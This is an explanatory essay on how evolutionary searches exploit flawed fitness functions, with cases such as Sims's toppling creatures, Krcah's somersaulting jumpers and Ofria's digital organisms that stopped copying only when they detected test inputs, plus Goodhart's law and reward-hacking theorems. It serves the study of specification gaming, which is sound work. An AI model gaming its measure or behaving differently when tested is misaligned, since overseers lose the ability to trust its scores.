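# Why an evolutionary search can optimise something other than its designer's goal

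## How an evolutionary search turns a goal into a score

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which a program looks for solutions to a problem by imitating biological evolution. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the high-scoring ones with small random changes, drops the rest, and repeats this for many generations. The idea is about as old as computers. People have used it to design robots and their controllers, neural networks, lenses, trading strategies and repairs to faulty software, often where they could recognise a good solution but not build one by hand.

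An evolutionary search has no access to what its designer wants. It gives each candidate a score, and over the generations high-scoring candidates fill the population. If a candidate can score highly without doing what the designer intended, the search may well end with that candidate. Researchers in the field have known this for decades, mostly as a nuisance and a source of funny stories. People who work on AI safety have since taken an interest because other ways of training machines also increase a score that stands in for a goal.

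### The evolutionary loop

Evolution doesn't depend on any particular material. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for it: replication, variation and differences in fitness. Replication and variation are easy to implement on a computer, since the program only has to copy a list of numbers in memory and alter a few at random, but defining fitness takes more thought.

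Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk. The engineer starts in simulation, because a physical robot can't run faster than real time and wears out after too many trials. The legs have to move in a coordinated cycle (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008, *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*), so just switching on the motors won't make the robot walk. Each leg has three joints, and the engineer describes a gait by two numbers per joint, how far the joint swings and when, which makes 24 numbers in all. These numbers are the candidate's genotype, the part that the program copies and alters. The candidate's behaviour is what the robot does when the numbers drive its legs.

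The program begins with, say, 200 lists of random numbers and evaluates them one by one. Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, divide an evaluation into four steps. The program translates the genotype into a phenotype (here, the working controller), puts the robot in its environment, lets it act for a while and observes the behaviour, and computes a fitness value from the observations. For the walking robot, the value could be its distance in metres from the starting point when it falls or time runs out. Almost all of the first 200 robots will fall over almost immediately, but some will land further from the starting point than others, and the search can start from those differences.

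The program then selects parents. In one common scheme, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total score. If three robots travel 0.1, 0.3 and 1.6 metres, their chances are 5, 15 and 80 per cent. The program then makes children from the parents. Crossover takes some numbers from one parent and the rest from another, and mutation makes small random changes to a few of them. The children replace the old population, and the cycle repeats until the program has run a set number of trials or some candidate passes a threshold.

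The search compares candidates only with each other. If no robot in a generation walks, one that covers 1.6 metres by diving onto its face will dominate, and its descendants will inherit the dive. The engineer can't weed out such robots by reading their genotypes, at least once the controllers are more complicated than 24 numbers, and so has to rely on the evaluation. Nelson and colleagues remark that it is difficult or impossible to tell a well-trained neural network from a poor one except by testing it, and neural networks were the most common controllers in the work they surveyed.

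### From the designer's goal to the parents of the next generation

The designer's goal is a robot that walks. The engineer also wants it to stay upright, work on a real floor as well as a simulated one, and not disturb the furniture, but leaves most of this goal unstated. The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate its score, here the distance it travelled. Distance is a proxy, a quantity the program can measure, used in place of a quality it can't.

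Scoring a robot by the rule requires a physics simulator to move it, a timer to stop the trial, and code to read its final position. Together, these form the evaluator, which produces the score the program uses to pick parents.

The program selects on *f(B(g))*, where *g* is a genotype, *B(g)* is what the robot does in the simulator, and *f* is the fitness function. The designer cares whether the robot with genotype *g* walks when somebody puts it on a real floor. The method depends on the assumption that a candidate with a high value of *f(B(g))* has reached that goal.

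For some problems, the score fully captures the goal. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, mention a standard exercise in which the program scores a string of zeros and ones by counting the ones, and the only goal is to maximise that count. This is harder when the goal is qualitative, and Lehman and colleagues write that experimenters often overestimate how accurately their measure reflects the success they have in mind. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Its score is its accuracy on a set of known cases, but its purpose is to allocate loans efficiently and within legal and moral norms.

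The assumption is that candidates with high scores walk well. It doesn't require every good walker to score well. If the simulated floor is too slippery and some excellent gait scores badly, the engineer loses that gait but may well find another. A bad walker with a high score does more damage, because selection multiplies it. Such a candidate is an exploit. People in AI safety use the term reward hacking when a search maximises the fitness function in some unexpected way without achieving the objective. Lehman distinguishes this from negative side effects, where the candidate achieves the goal but causes harm that the function doesn't penalise, as when a robot reaches its destination but knocks over a vase on the way.

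Economists and social scientists had already met a version of the problem in human institutions. Charles Goodhart (2006) restates the economic law named after him as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to any metric that people optimise past the point where doing so helps. Campbell's law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), holds that the more weight a society's decisions give to a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In the social cases, people typically know about the measure and adjust to it. An evolutionary search requires no such knowledge. Random variation in the twenty-four numbers produces a robot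 that dives, and selection keeps it because it scores well.

### Judging success and guiding the search

The fitness score both defines the goal and guides the search, according to Doncieux's lecture slides *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics* (2014). A fitness function can do one of these well and the other badly.

Suppose the engineer stops scoring distance and instead gives 1 to any robot that walks upright and unaided across a room full of rubble, and 0 to every other robot. This is hard to fault as a judgement of success, but it can't guide the search at the start, because all 200 random robots score 0 and the program has no basis for selecting among them. Researchers call this failure to get started the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues call this kind of scoring function aggregate, because it counts what a robot has accomplished and ignores how. They give the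 example of a robot that has to find objects and carry them to a nest, and is scored on the number of objects in the nest at the end of the trial. If the objects are sparse, a random controller has almost no chance of delivering even one.

Distance travelled has the opposite fault. It guides the search from the first generation, but a long dive can get the same score as a short walk.

Designers usually deal with a lack of guidance by adding hints to the function, giving points for parts of a solution that they expect to work or for getting close. In the survey by Nelson and colleagues, functions with such terms make up by far the largest group. Each hint relies on a guess about the solution, so it adds another way for the score to diverge from the goal. If the designer wants a robot to avoid obstacles and gives points for turning whenever the front sensors fire, the population evolves to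 do exactly that, which is narrower than avoiding obstacles. Even partial credit for nearness to a target assumes that nearer is better, which may be false in a building full of walls and corridors. Without hints the search may never get started, but with many hints it mostly tunes a strategy that the designer already had in mind.

A fitness function can stop guiding the search late in a run as well as early. Nelson and colleagues describe runs in which scores level off after many generations because the function no longer distinguishes between the remaining candidates.

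Vié and colleagues use an analogy that separates the score's two jobs, defining the target and guiding the search towards it. They compare the population to hikers looking for the highest mountain in a country, each of whom sees only the ground nearby. Height represents fitness. The highest summit may not be where the designer wants the hikers to end up, and walking uphill may not get them to that summit. In rugged country, the slope underfoot may lead to a minor peak and away from the main one. Researchers call this deception: following fitness takes the search away from the solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) responded by no longer using the score to guide the search. Their method, novelty search, selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones and uses the performance measure only to recognise a solution.

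Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, divide additions to fitness functions into goal refiners, which change what counts as the best solution, and process helpers, which make the search more efficient without changing the best solution. It can be easy to overlook that an addition changes the goal. For example, engineers often add random noise to a simulator so that the search won't depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues point out that this also changes the goal, because a gait that is faster but slightly less tolerant of noise now loses to a slower, more tolerant one.

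### Selection without a written score

So far the designer has decided what counts as good. Lehman and colleagues call this artificial selection and compare it to a horse breeder mating the fastest animals. It is the usual approach in engineering.

Software can also run something closer to natural selection. In the simulated worlds of artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers and other media, digital organisms compete for processor time or for storage space to copy themselves into. Organisms that copy themselves successfully leave descendants and others disappear, without any fitness function or target. The outcome depends on effective fitness, which is a lineage's actual rate of successful reproduction. Researchers build these worlds mainly to study evolution, which they can do far faster than with animals.

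An exploit in the strict sense can't arise in such a world, because there is no separate score that could diverge from reproduction. But a researcher who builds one to study a particular trait may find that the population reproduces well by some other means, and then can't use the experiment to answer the original question.

Many systems fall between selective breeding and natural selection. In embodied evolution, a population of robots evolves while carrying out its task, and a robot's chance of passing on its genetic material can depend on how many other robots it meets. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) describes how selection can then favour robots that seek out others, alongside or at the expense of the task the designer specified. Even the simulated walker is under some selection for robustness to mutation, which its fitness function doesn't measure, because a gait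 that scores well but fails after the slightest mutation will leave few good descendants.

### Where the chain can break

Nobody has a good count of how often these things happen. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They judge that a divergence between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select is probably the commonest surprise in the field. But this is the opinion of experienced people about a collection that they picked for its surprises. The ordinary literature leans the other way: Nelson and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed generally report success, and suspect that most failed attempts never reached print. The kinds of failure are much better established than their frequency. For the walking robot they look like this:

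- The fitness function leaves out part of the goal. The simulated creatures that Karl Sims bred for speed over the ground in the 1990s at first grew tall and fell over.
- The simulator, or the hardware, departs from the world that the designer has in mind. A mistake in the simulated physics may carry a robot across the floor with no walking at all.
- The tests or the scoring code accept what they ought to reject. A robot that has to pass ten trials needs a gait for those ten trials, and they may have something in common that the engineer never noticed.
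- Something besides the score affects which candidates leave descendants, such as how well a gait survives mutation.
- The score would rank a finished walker first, but the early steps towards walking score worse than a good dive, and the search never gets past diving.

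## Measures that leave out part of the goal

An evolutionary search can compute every score correctly and still produce the wrong behaviour if the fitness function leaves out a condition that its designer took for granted. The best-known case is the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994. Each creature had a body of jointed rigid blocks and a small network that took input from its sensors and drove its joints, and the search altered both body and network. Sims wanted the creatures to move over land by walking, crawling or wriggling, and he scored each one on its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

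Height was an advantage because a taller body moves further when it falls. If a rigid pole ten metres tall topples about its foot, its middle ends up five metres to the side, so it averages half a metre per second over a ten-second trial without moving a joint. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. To do as well by crawling, a creature needs limbs in roughly the right places and a network that moves them in a useful order. This loophole doesn't arise when an engineer evolves only the gait of a fixed four-legged robot, because the search can't change the robot's height.

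Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before measuring it. The simulator first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. His score for swimming included two similar precautions, which a person asking for a swimmer would be unlikely to mention. It used a creature's greatest distance from its starting point, so that swimming in circles wouldn't earn a high score, and it gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so that one good push at the start wasn't enough.

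The missing condition can also lie in the trial, even when the formula is sound. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a new task loses what it learnt before. They needed networks that could learn during their lifetimes, so they presented objects to each network several times and rewarded or punished it for eating them. They randomly changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that no network could inherit the answer. High-scoring networks appeared, but they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Lehman and colleagues explain that food and poison had always alternated, so a network could choose correctly by refusing the next object after food and eating it after poison. The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order of the objects.

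### What experts know but don't write down

In seismic prospecting, geologists set off an explosion near the surface and record the echoes from boundaries deep in the rock. They use the recordings to estimate how fast sound travels at each point underground, which shows where the layers are. *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* (Schoenauer and Sebag) describes an attempt to evolve such a velocity map. One way to score a candidate map is to simulate the explosion in it and compare the simulated echoes with the recorded ones. The geologists preferred a measure called Semblance, which is about ten times faster and which they thought was more robust. Semblance uses the candidate map to turn the recordings into images of the rock, then checks whether the echoes in those images line up horizontally, as they do when the map is right.

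The team first tried Semblance on echoes computed from an invented underground, so they knew the true map. The search found maps that made no geological sense but scored better than the true one. Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers*, wrote that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could mistake such a layout for a solution. This is the clearest case here of a faulty measure, because the team knew the right answer and it scored worse than wrong ones.

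Semblance relies on the fact that a correct map makes the echoes line up. The search needed every map that does this to be correct, but some wrong maps do it too. Geologists had still used the measure successfully. Schoenauer and Sebag argue that some widely accepted measures depend on common-sense rules that an evolutionary search doesn't have. Geologists know that velocities don't jump wildly from one block of rock to the next and that deep rock isn't slow, so they would never propose the wrong maps that score well on Semblance.

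The team fixed the problem by alternating the two measures. The search ran for five to ten generations on Semblance and then for two to five on the slow comparison, which eliminated the absurd maps. After 200 hours of computing, the best maps were within about 12 per cent of the true velocities on average, on part of the test model.

Lens specifications can also leave out whether a lens is practical to make. Before a 1990 conference, the organisers held a competition to design the best lens with a focal length of 100 millimetres, an aperture of f/3 and a field of 15 degrees, using four elements of the same glass. According to Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN*, there were 44 entries, the top five were essentially the same, and people speculated that this was the best possible solution. Lehman and colleagues report that an evolutionary search by Christian Gagné and colleagues later beat the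 designs thought to be optimal by a factor of two. The evolved design met every formal specification, but one element was more than 20 metres thick, or over 200 times the focal length.

Whether the 20-metre lens is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. It is a good answer to the competition problem, but anybody who hoped to put it in a camera would reject it at a glance. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992) presents a hand-designed solution without claiming that it is practical, because the problem didn't require a practical lens. Lehman and colleagues don't record a fix, but the obvious one would be a limit on thickness.

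A fuller specification removes such absurdities but can still leave out something that matters, such as tolerance to manufacturing errors. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) compared an expert, who worked for about 40 hours, with an evolutionary search on a real imaging lens that had to be less than 44 millimetres long overall. Both designs met the specification, and the evolved lens focused light to a spot about half the size of the expert's. The team then simulated 20 copies of each lens with small manufacturing errors, such as an element slightly too thick or slightly off centre. The spot grew by an average of 300 per cent for the expert's lens and 850 per cent for the evolved one, which wiped out the evolved lens's advantage. Twenty copies give only a rough average, but an error in the thickness of one element alone enlarged the evolved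 lens's spot by 1,500 per cent.

The score did not account for manufacturing errors. A human designer discards shapes that are too sensitive to such errors from experience, and Thibault and colleagues describe judging a lens's shape as closer to personal feeling than to something easily quantified. But tolerance to errors can be calculated, and they thought the search could handle the problem if it used that tolerance as a second criterion.

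### Exploits and side effects

Lehman distinguishes exploits from negative side effects. Sims's fallers and the networks that ignored their food are exploits. Lehman's office-cleaning robot could go wrong in either way. If it earns a point for every mess it cleans up, it can exploit the measure by making messes to clean, which raises its score without improving the office. It could also clean the office properly but break a vase, which would be a negative side effect.

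To stop the mess-making, the designer has to change how the function measures cleaning, for instance by scoring the state of the office at the end. That change would not protect the vase, so the function also needs a penalty for damaging things that have no part in the task. Lehman mentions research on penalising any change to the environment as one general approach.

Side effects are also harder to discover in the usual experiments. Lehman points out that most simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics contain only walls and the objects the task needs. A robot in such a world has nothing valuable to break. Experimenters notice exploits during development because they see a creature fall over, but a harmful side effect may not appear until the robot enters a furnished room.

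Lehman's distinction depends on whether the function omitted part of the task or something outside it, and the answer can change with how the goal is described. If the goal is to clean the office without breaking anything, the robot that breaks the vase has failed at it. The evolved imaging lens is hard to classify for the same reason. It is a success if the goal was a design that meets the specification, but a poor result if the goal was a lens to manufacture. In both examples, the function omitted something the designer cared about.

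### Patching and rerunning

Lehman writes that, in practice, people deal with exploits by iteration. They try an intuitive fitness function, get a result they didn't want, understand it in hindsight, change the function and run the search again. Sometimes the new search finds another exploit.

Peter Krcah went through this cycle when he tried to evolve creatures that jump as high as possible. He first measured the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the trial. The search produced some jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that got about 7 centimetres off the ground, but it also produced towers that stood still. If weight is evenly spread, the centre of gravity of a 15-centimetre jumper starts at 7.5 centimetres and peaks at about 14.5. A motionless 30-centimetre tower scores higher because its centre of gravity is already at 15.

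Krcah therefore stopped measuring the centre of gravity and instead measured the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start of the trial. Under this measure, a tower that stood still scored almost nothing. In the next experiments some creatures improved their jumps nearly tenfold, and they were again extremely tall, with a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the trial the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so the length of the pole counted as the height of the jump.

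The patch removed one way for a tall body to score well but left another. Neither measure required the whole body to be off the ground at once, as it is in a jump. If *hᵢ(t)* is the height of block *i* at time *t*, and *k* is the block that starts lowest, Krcah's second measure was the maximum of *hₖ(t)* over the trial. A stricter measure would take the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment, minᵢ *hᵢ(t)*, and use its maximum over the trial. The somersaulter would score badly on it, because its head is near the ground when its foot is in the air. Sims had used a similar measure for his own jumpers, the height of the lowest part of the body, but some of them still gained height through a fault in the simulator's collision code.

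Judged by Krcah's numbers alone, the patch would have seemed to work very well. He found the somersaults by watching the creatures. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to look at their evolved solutions regularly and to search their set-up, as an adversary would, for ways to score without doing the task.

Patching the fitness function doesn't always work. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used their well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next run achieved excellent energies by breaking another physical law, and they then gave up the collaboration.

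Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could isolate a different effect. His system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying whenever they received them. Ofria changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, at random, so a fraction of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. His third method worked by measuring copying as the organisms ran in their normal environment, instead of in a separate test. It tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed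 any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### Would a correct function solve the problem?

One can fairly object that these are all ordinary mistakes. Researchers who study learning in animals and people routinely randomise the order in which they present items, and Ellefsen and his colleagues' experiment needed only the same precaution. Letting creatures settle to the ground at the start solved Sims's problem with falling creatures. We can now name the missing condition in each case, and Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what a fitness function will produce. On this view, the designers chose the wrong fitness function, and a correct one would have given them what they wanted.

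When the missing knowledge is a precise rule, the designer can often build it into the search from the start and get better results. Schoenauer and Sebag give an example from mechanics, where the task was to find a formula for the force on a hard point pressed into a material. Most formulas assembled at random are nonsense because they mix units inconsistently, for instance by adding metres to seconds. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates only formulas with consistent units, ending in newtons. For expressions up to a certain size, this cut the number of candidates from about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ to about 5.5 × 10⁷, and the results improved by an average of six standard deviations.

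The geologists' knowledge was much harder to write down. They could name a few rules about jumps in velocity and slow rock at depth, but Schoenauer and Sebag found even these very difficult to build into the search. Lehman makes the general case about side effects, calling it "often unrealistic, and at best tedious" to anticipate every contingency and write it into the function. The same reasoning applies to exploits, at least for goals that depend on a lot of background knowledge. A designer excludes the bad solutions that come to mind, which are mostly ones a person might have proposed, but selection can also favour others.

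Each added condition also needs its own measure. *Emergent Morphology*, which evolves simulated animals, adds three terms to the locomotion score to make the results look more realistic: a reward for holding the head high, a penalty for moving it about and a penalty for hitting it on the ground. Someone must choose a weight for each term. The reward is proportional to the head's average height, so an animal can earn more of it just by being taller, much as Krcah's towers earned their points.

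An incomplete measure can also be repaired without a list of exclusions. The slow comparison in the seismic project removed absurd maps that nobody had described in advance, because an absurd map that lines up the echoes will usually fail to reproduce the recordings. Thibault and colleagues explain that in lens design the design with the best score isn't always the best one to make, so a designer examines one or two promising candidates from a global search and refines them. Both approaches take more time than a formula, either computing time or an expert's time.

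The objection is strongest for narrow tasks in simulation, where a bad result wastes only an afternoon and faults such as a creature falling over are easy to see. Even there, the designer usually arrives at "the correct function" only after several rounds of watching things go wrong. The objection is weaker when a fault is hard to see. Both imaging lenses met their specification, and the team found the evolved lens's weakness only because they ran a further analysis that the fitness function didn't include.

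### What the collected cases can support

Much of this evidence comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, first released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2020. The organisers asked for accounts on digital evolution mailing lists, chose what they call a "greatest hits" from the 90 submissions, and made the contributors co-authors. The accounts are first-hand, which is an advantage over stories retold across several laboratories. But they can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur, because nobody knows how many experiments the contributors had run without incident, or how many people on the lists had nothing to send in.

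Lehman and colleagues sort the 32 published anecdotes into four groups, and only the first consists of misspecified fitness functions. The others cover bugs that evolution exposed, results that exceeded expectations and resemblances to living things. Some of the anecdotes are pleasant surprises, such as an evolved table that somebody built and used for nearly two decades.

Some cases are better supported than others. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers a video of outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating. The geological case has a published account and a known right answer. The only support for the 20-metre lens is a couple of sentences in the collection, and Thibault and colleagues, who include members of the same team, describe evolved entries to the competition problem that were only slightly better than the experts' best. Each case is enough to show that a particular kind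 of omission can happen. The cases come from fields as varied as geology, optics and neural networks, so the trouble is probably not limited to one kind of problem.

Ordinary papers can't show how often fitness functions fail, because the failures often go unreported. According to Lehman, this is because a failed fitness function looks like the experimenter's own mistake and usually comes before the polished experiment. The 2018 collection proposes a survey of how often researchers get surprising results, but concedes that it would still depend on what they chose to report.

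## Why stronger selection finds the errors in a measure

Elementary probability shows why such failures become more likely as a search gets stronger. Suppose a measure overrates some candidates, underrates others and is right on average. These errors cancel out in the average of a large population, but an evolutionary search picks candidates from the top, where overrated ones are more likely to be.

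### The best of a thousand

Let a candidate's score be *U* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is its true value to the designer and *E* is the measure's error. Suppose *V* and *E* are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The program draws 1,000 candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

The variances of independent quantities add, so *U* has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. *V* and *E* have the same distribution, so each contributes half of the winning score on average. The winner's true value and its error are therefore both about 2.3, even though the average error of all 1,000 candidates is close to zero.

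The same reasoning works for an error with any variance σ². With normal distributions, the expected true value at a given score *u* is *u* multiplied by Cov(*V*, *U*)/Var(*U*). The covariance is 1 because *E* is independent of *V*, and the variance of *U* is 1 + σ². The expected true value is therefore *u*/(1 + σ²), and error makes up the rest of the score. If the errors are typically twice as large as the real differences between candidates, σ² is 4 and true value makes up, on average, only a fifth of the winning score.

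This share doesn't depend on the number of candidates. With σ² = 1, the best of ten candidates scores about 2.2 and is worth 1.1, and the best of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth 3.4. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the gap between its score and its value is about three times as large.

Running more trials per candidate reduces only the part of the error that changes from trial to trial. If all of *E* comes from luck, such as where the robot starts, averaging four trials cuts its variance to a quarter and raises the true share from 50 to 80 per cent. Averaging would not have corrected the error for Krcah's motionless towers, because they would have received the same undeserved height in every trial.

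The designer can also discount the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this kind of error as the easiest to correct, since Bayesian statistics gives the right discount. In the example, the designer would halve every score. That makes the designer's expectations accurate but leaves the candidates in the same order, so the program still picks the same parents. Discounting changes the choice only if the designer knows that some candidates' scores are less reliable than others.

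### Rare exploits and very large errors

In the normal model every candidate has some error, but many reported exploits seem to involve a measure that works well for almost every candidate and fails badly for a few. Suppose that 1 random candidate in 10,000 scores higher than any legitimate solution and has no true value. The chance that *n* independent samples include at least one such exploit is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is about 1 per cent for 100 samples, 63 per cent for 10,000 and 99.995 per cent for 100,000. A designer who tests the measure on 100 random candidates will therefore probably find nothing wrong, even though a search through 100,000 will almost certainly end with an exploit.

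An evolutionary run with 200 candidates and 500 generations makes 100,000 evaluations, but they aren't independent samples, because children resemble their parents. Suppose one candidate in a population of 200 exploits an error in the measure, scores twice as much as each of the others, and passes the trick on to all its children. If candidates are selected in proportion to their scores, the ratio of exploiting candidates to the rest starts at 1 to 199 and doubles on average in each generation. Exploiting candidates make up more than half the population after eight generations and about 95 per cent after twelve. The first one has roughly a one in five chance of dying out early through bad luck, and harmful mutations slow the takeover, but a single discovery of the trick can be enough.

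Inheritance also changes how easily the search finds an exploit. The figure of 1 in 10,000 describes random candidates, and after a few generations the population is no longer random. If a slightly taller creature falls slightly further, selection can build a very tall one in small steps, even if random sampling would almost never produce one. But if everything near the exploit scores badly, the search may move away from that region and become less likely than random sampling to find the exploit.

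The effect of selection also depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the sum of a goal and an error for several kinds of distribution. With normal errors, selection on the score has only the mild effect described above. Very large errors are much more common if the errors follow a power law. If they do, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value.

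Suppose *V* is still standard normal, but the error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*². A true value of 10 is practically impossible, whereas 1 candidate in 100 has an error above 10. A very high score therefore almost always comes from a huge error and gives hardly any information about *V*. The expected true value is about 1 for a candidate that scores 4, about 0.3 for one that scores 10 and about 0.15 for one that scores 20. Past a certain point, more selection undoes the gains of milder selection, and the winner's expected true value is about the same as that of a candidate picked at random.

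Errors like these could come from a fault that can add almost any amount to a score, such as a simulator error that throws a robot into the air. They can't occur in a count of passed tests, because the count has a maximum, though a rare exploit can still reach it.

These calculations assume that the error is independent of the true value, but in real measures it often isn't. The error in Krcah's measure depended on the creature's height, which probably also affects how well it can jump. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the effect without assuming independence.

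### Which forms of Goodhart's law need an opponent?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a metric can break its connection with the goal. They call the effect in the normal model "regressional" and write that it "cannot be avoided" when the metric is inexact.

In the extremal form, selection moves the population to a region where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. This may happen because the designer fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases, or because conditions change at the extremes, as when the wind exceeds the speed that a gauge can measure. The height of the centre of gravity is a reasonable measure of jumping for creatures of similar build, but selecting for it produced towers, for which it measured how tall they were instead of how well they jumped. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form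 to extrapolation, and argues that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

Both forms apply directly to an evolutionary search because they require only selection pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant give evolutionary selection as an example of such pressure.

The causal form arises when somebody's action on the system changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind. Choosing among existing candidates isn't this kind of action, but mutation changes a candidate, and may change something that affects only the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned stand-in for human judgement, describes a similar case. Long answers may tend to be good because informative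 answers are long, but selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better. The paper treats the causal form as a generalisation of the regressional one and predicts that the two will look alike in its experiments. The distinction matters little for an evolutionary search, where any inherited change that raises the score can spread.

The adversarial form requires another agent with its own goals, such as an employee who learns how the firm calculates bonuses. Random mutation has no goals. Mutation and the deletion of fast copiers are enough to explain why Ofria's digital organisms stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs, though the organisms may look like adversaries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term for a system that actively manipulates the measure. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, but considered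 it plausible that later ones could. An evolutionary search could then fit the adversarial form if its candidates could plan against the measure.

### What can be proved about hackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when improving a proxy could lower the true reward. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and they call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

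Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy only if it includes more of the two counted rooms, and adding the kitchen to the other set can at most make the two sets equal in value to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. Their rule of thumb is that a designer can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail in the proxy.

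The two-room proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can instead clean each room with some probability, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but has a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

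Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy has this problem. If policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function increases fastest in one direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions agree, some small change in policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The problem remains even among policies that are already close to the best on the proxy.

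For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the frequencies of the different policies not all lie on one line. An evolutionary search also has a finite set of candidates, because a computer stores a genotype with limited precision. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so it gives the engineer with the walking robot no reason to think that distance travelled is one.

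The theorem doesn't show that almost every fitness function will fail in practice. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if both are very poor and no search would ever have to choose between them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and that a hackable proxy might be safe with high probability or under limited optimisation. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The theorem applies to rewards that add up over time, so it doesn't directly cover a fitness function such as the greatest height reached in a trial.

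*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to simulators. Here the reward is correct, but the simulated world differs from the real one, so the two may rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. On large sets of policies, such a reversal is again unavoidable unless the simulator preserves the true ranking or all policies are equally good in one of the worlds. The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy for a finite set of policies don't guarantee a safe simulator. However, the paper derives a time horizon within which a relaxed version of safety holds, so a simulator may be trustworthy for short plans even if it isn't for long ones.

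### Solutions that fill more of the space

One reason a search might find an exploit before a legitimate solution with an equally good score is that there may be many more ways to build the exploit. If exploits make up a share *p* of all candidates and legitimate solutions a share *q*, the first success in a series of random samples is an exploit with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). If exploits are 100 times as common, this probability is about 99 per cent. In an evolutionary search, the descendants of that first success may then take over before a legitimate solution appears. Lehman and colleagues similarly observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the intended result.

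The argument applies equally to good solutions that the designer didn't expect. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small robots in a 130 by 200 centimetre pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and its task was to reach the lamp. The more often a robot reached the lamp, the more often it broadcast its control settings to its neighbours, and the less likely it was to accept settings from others.

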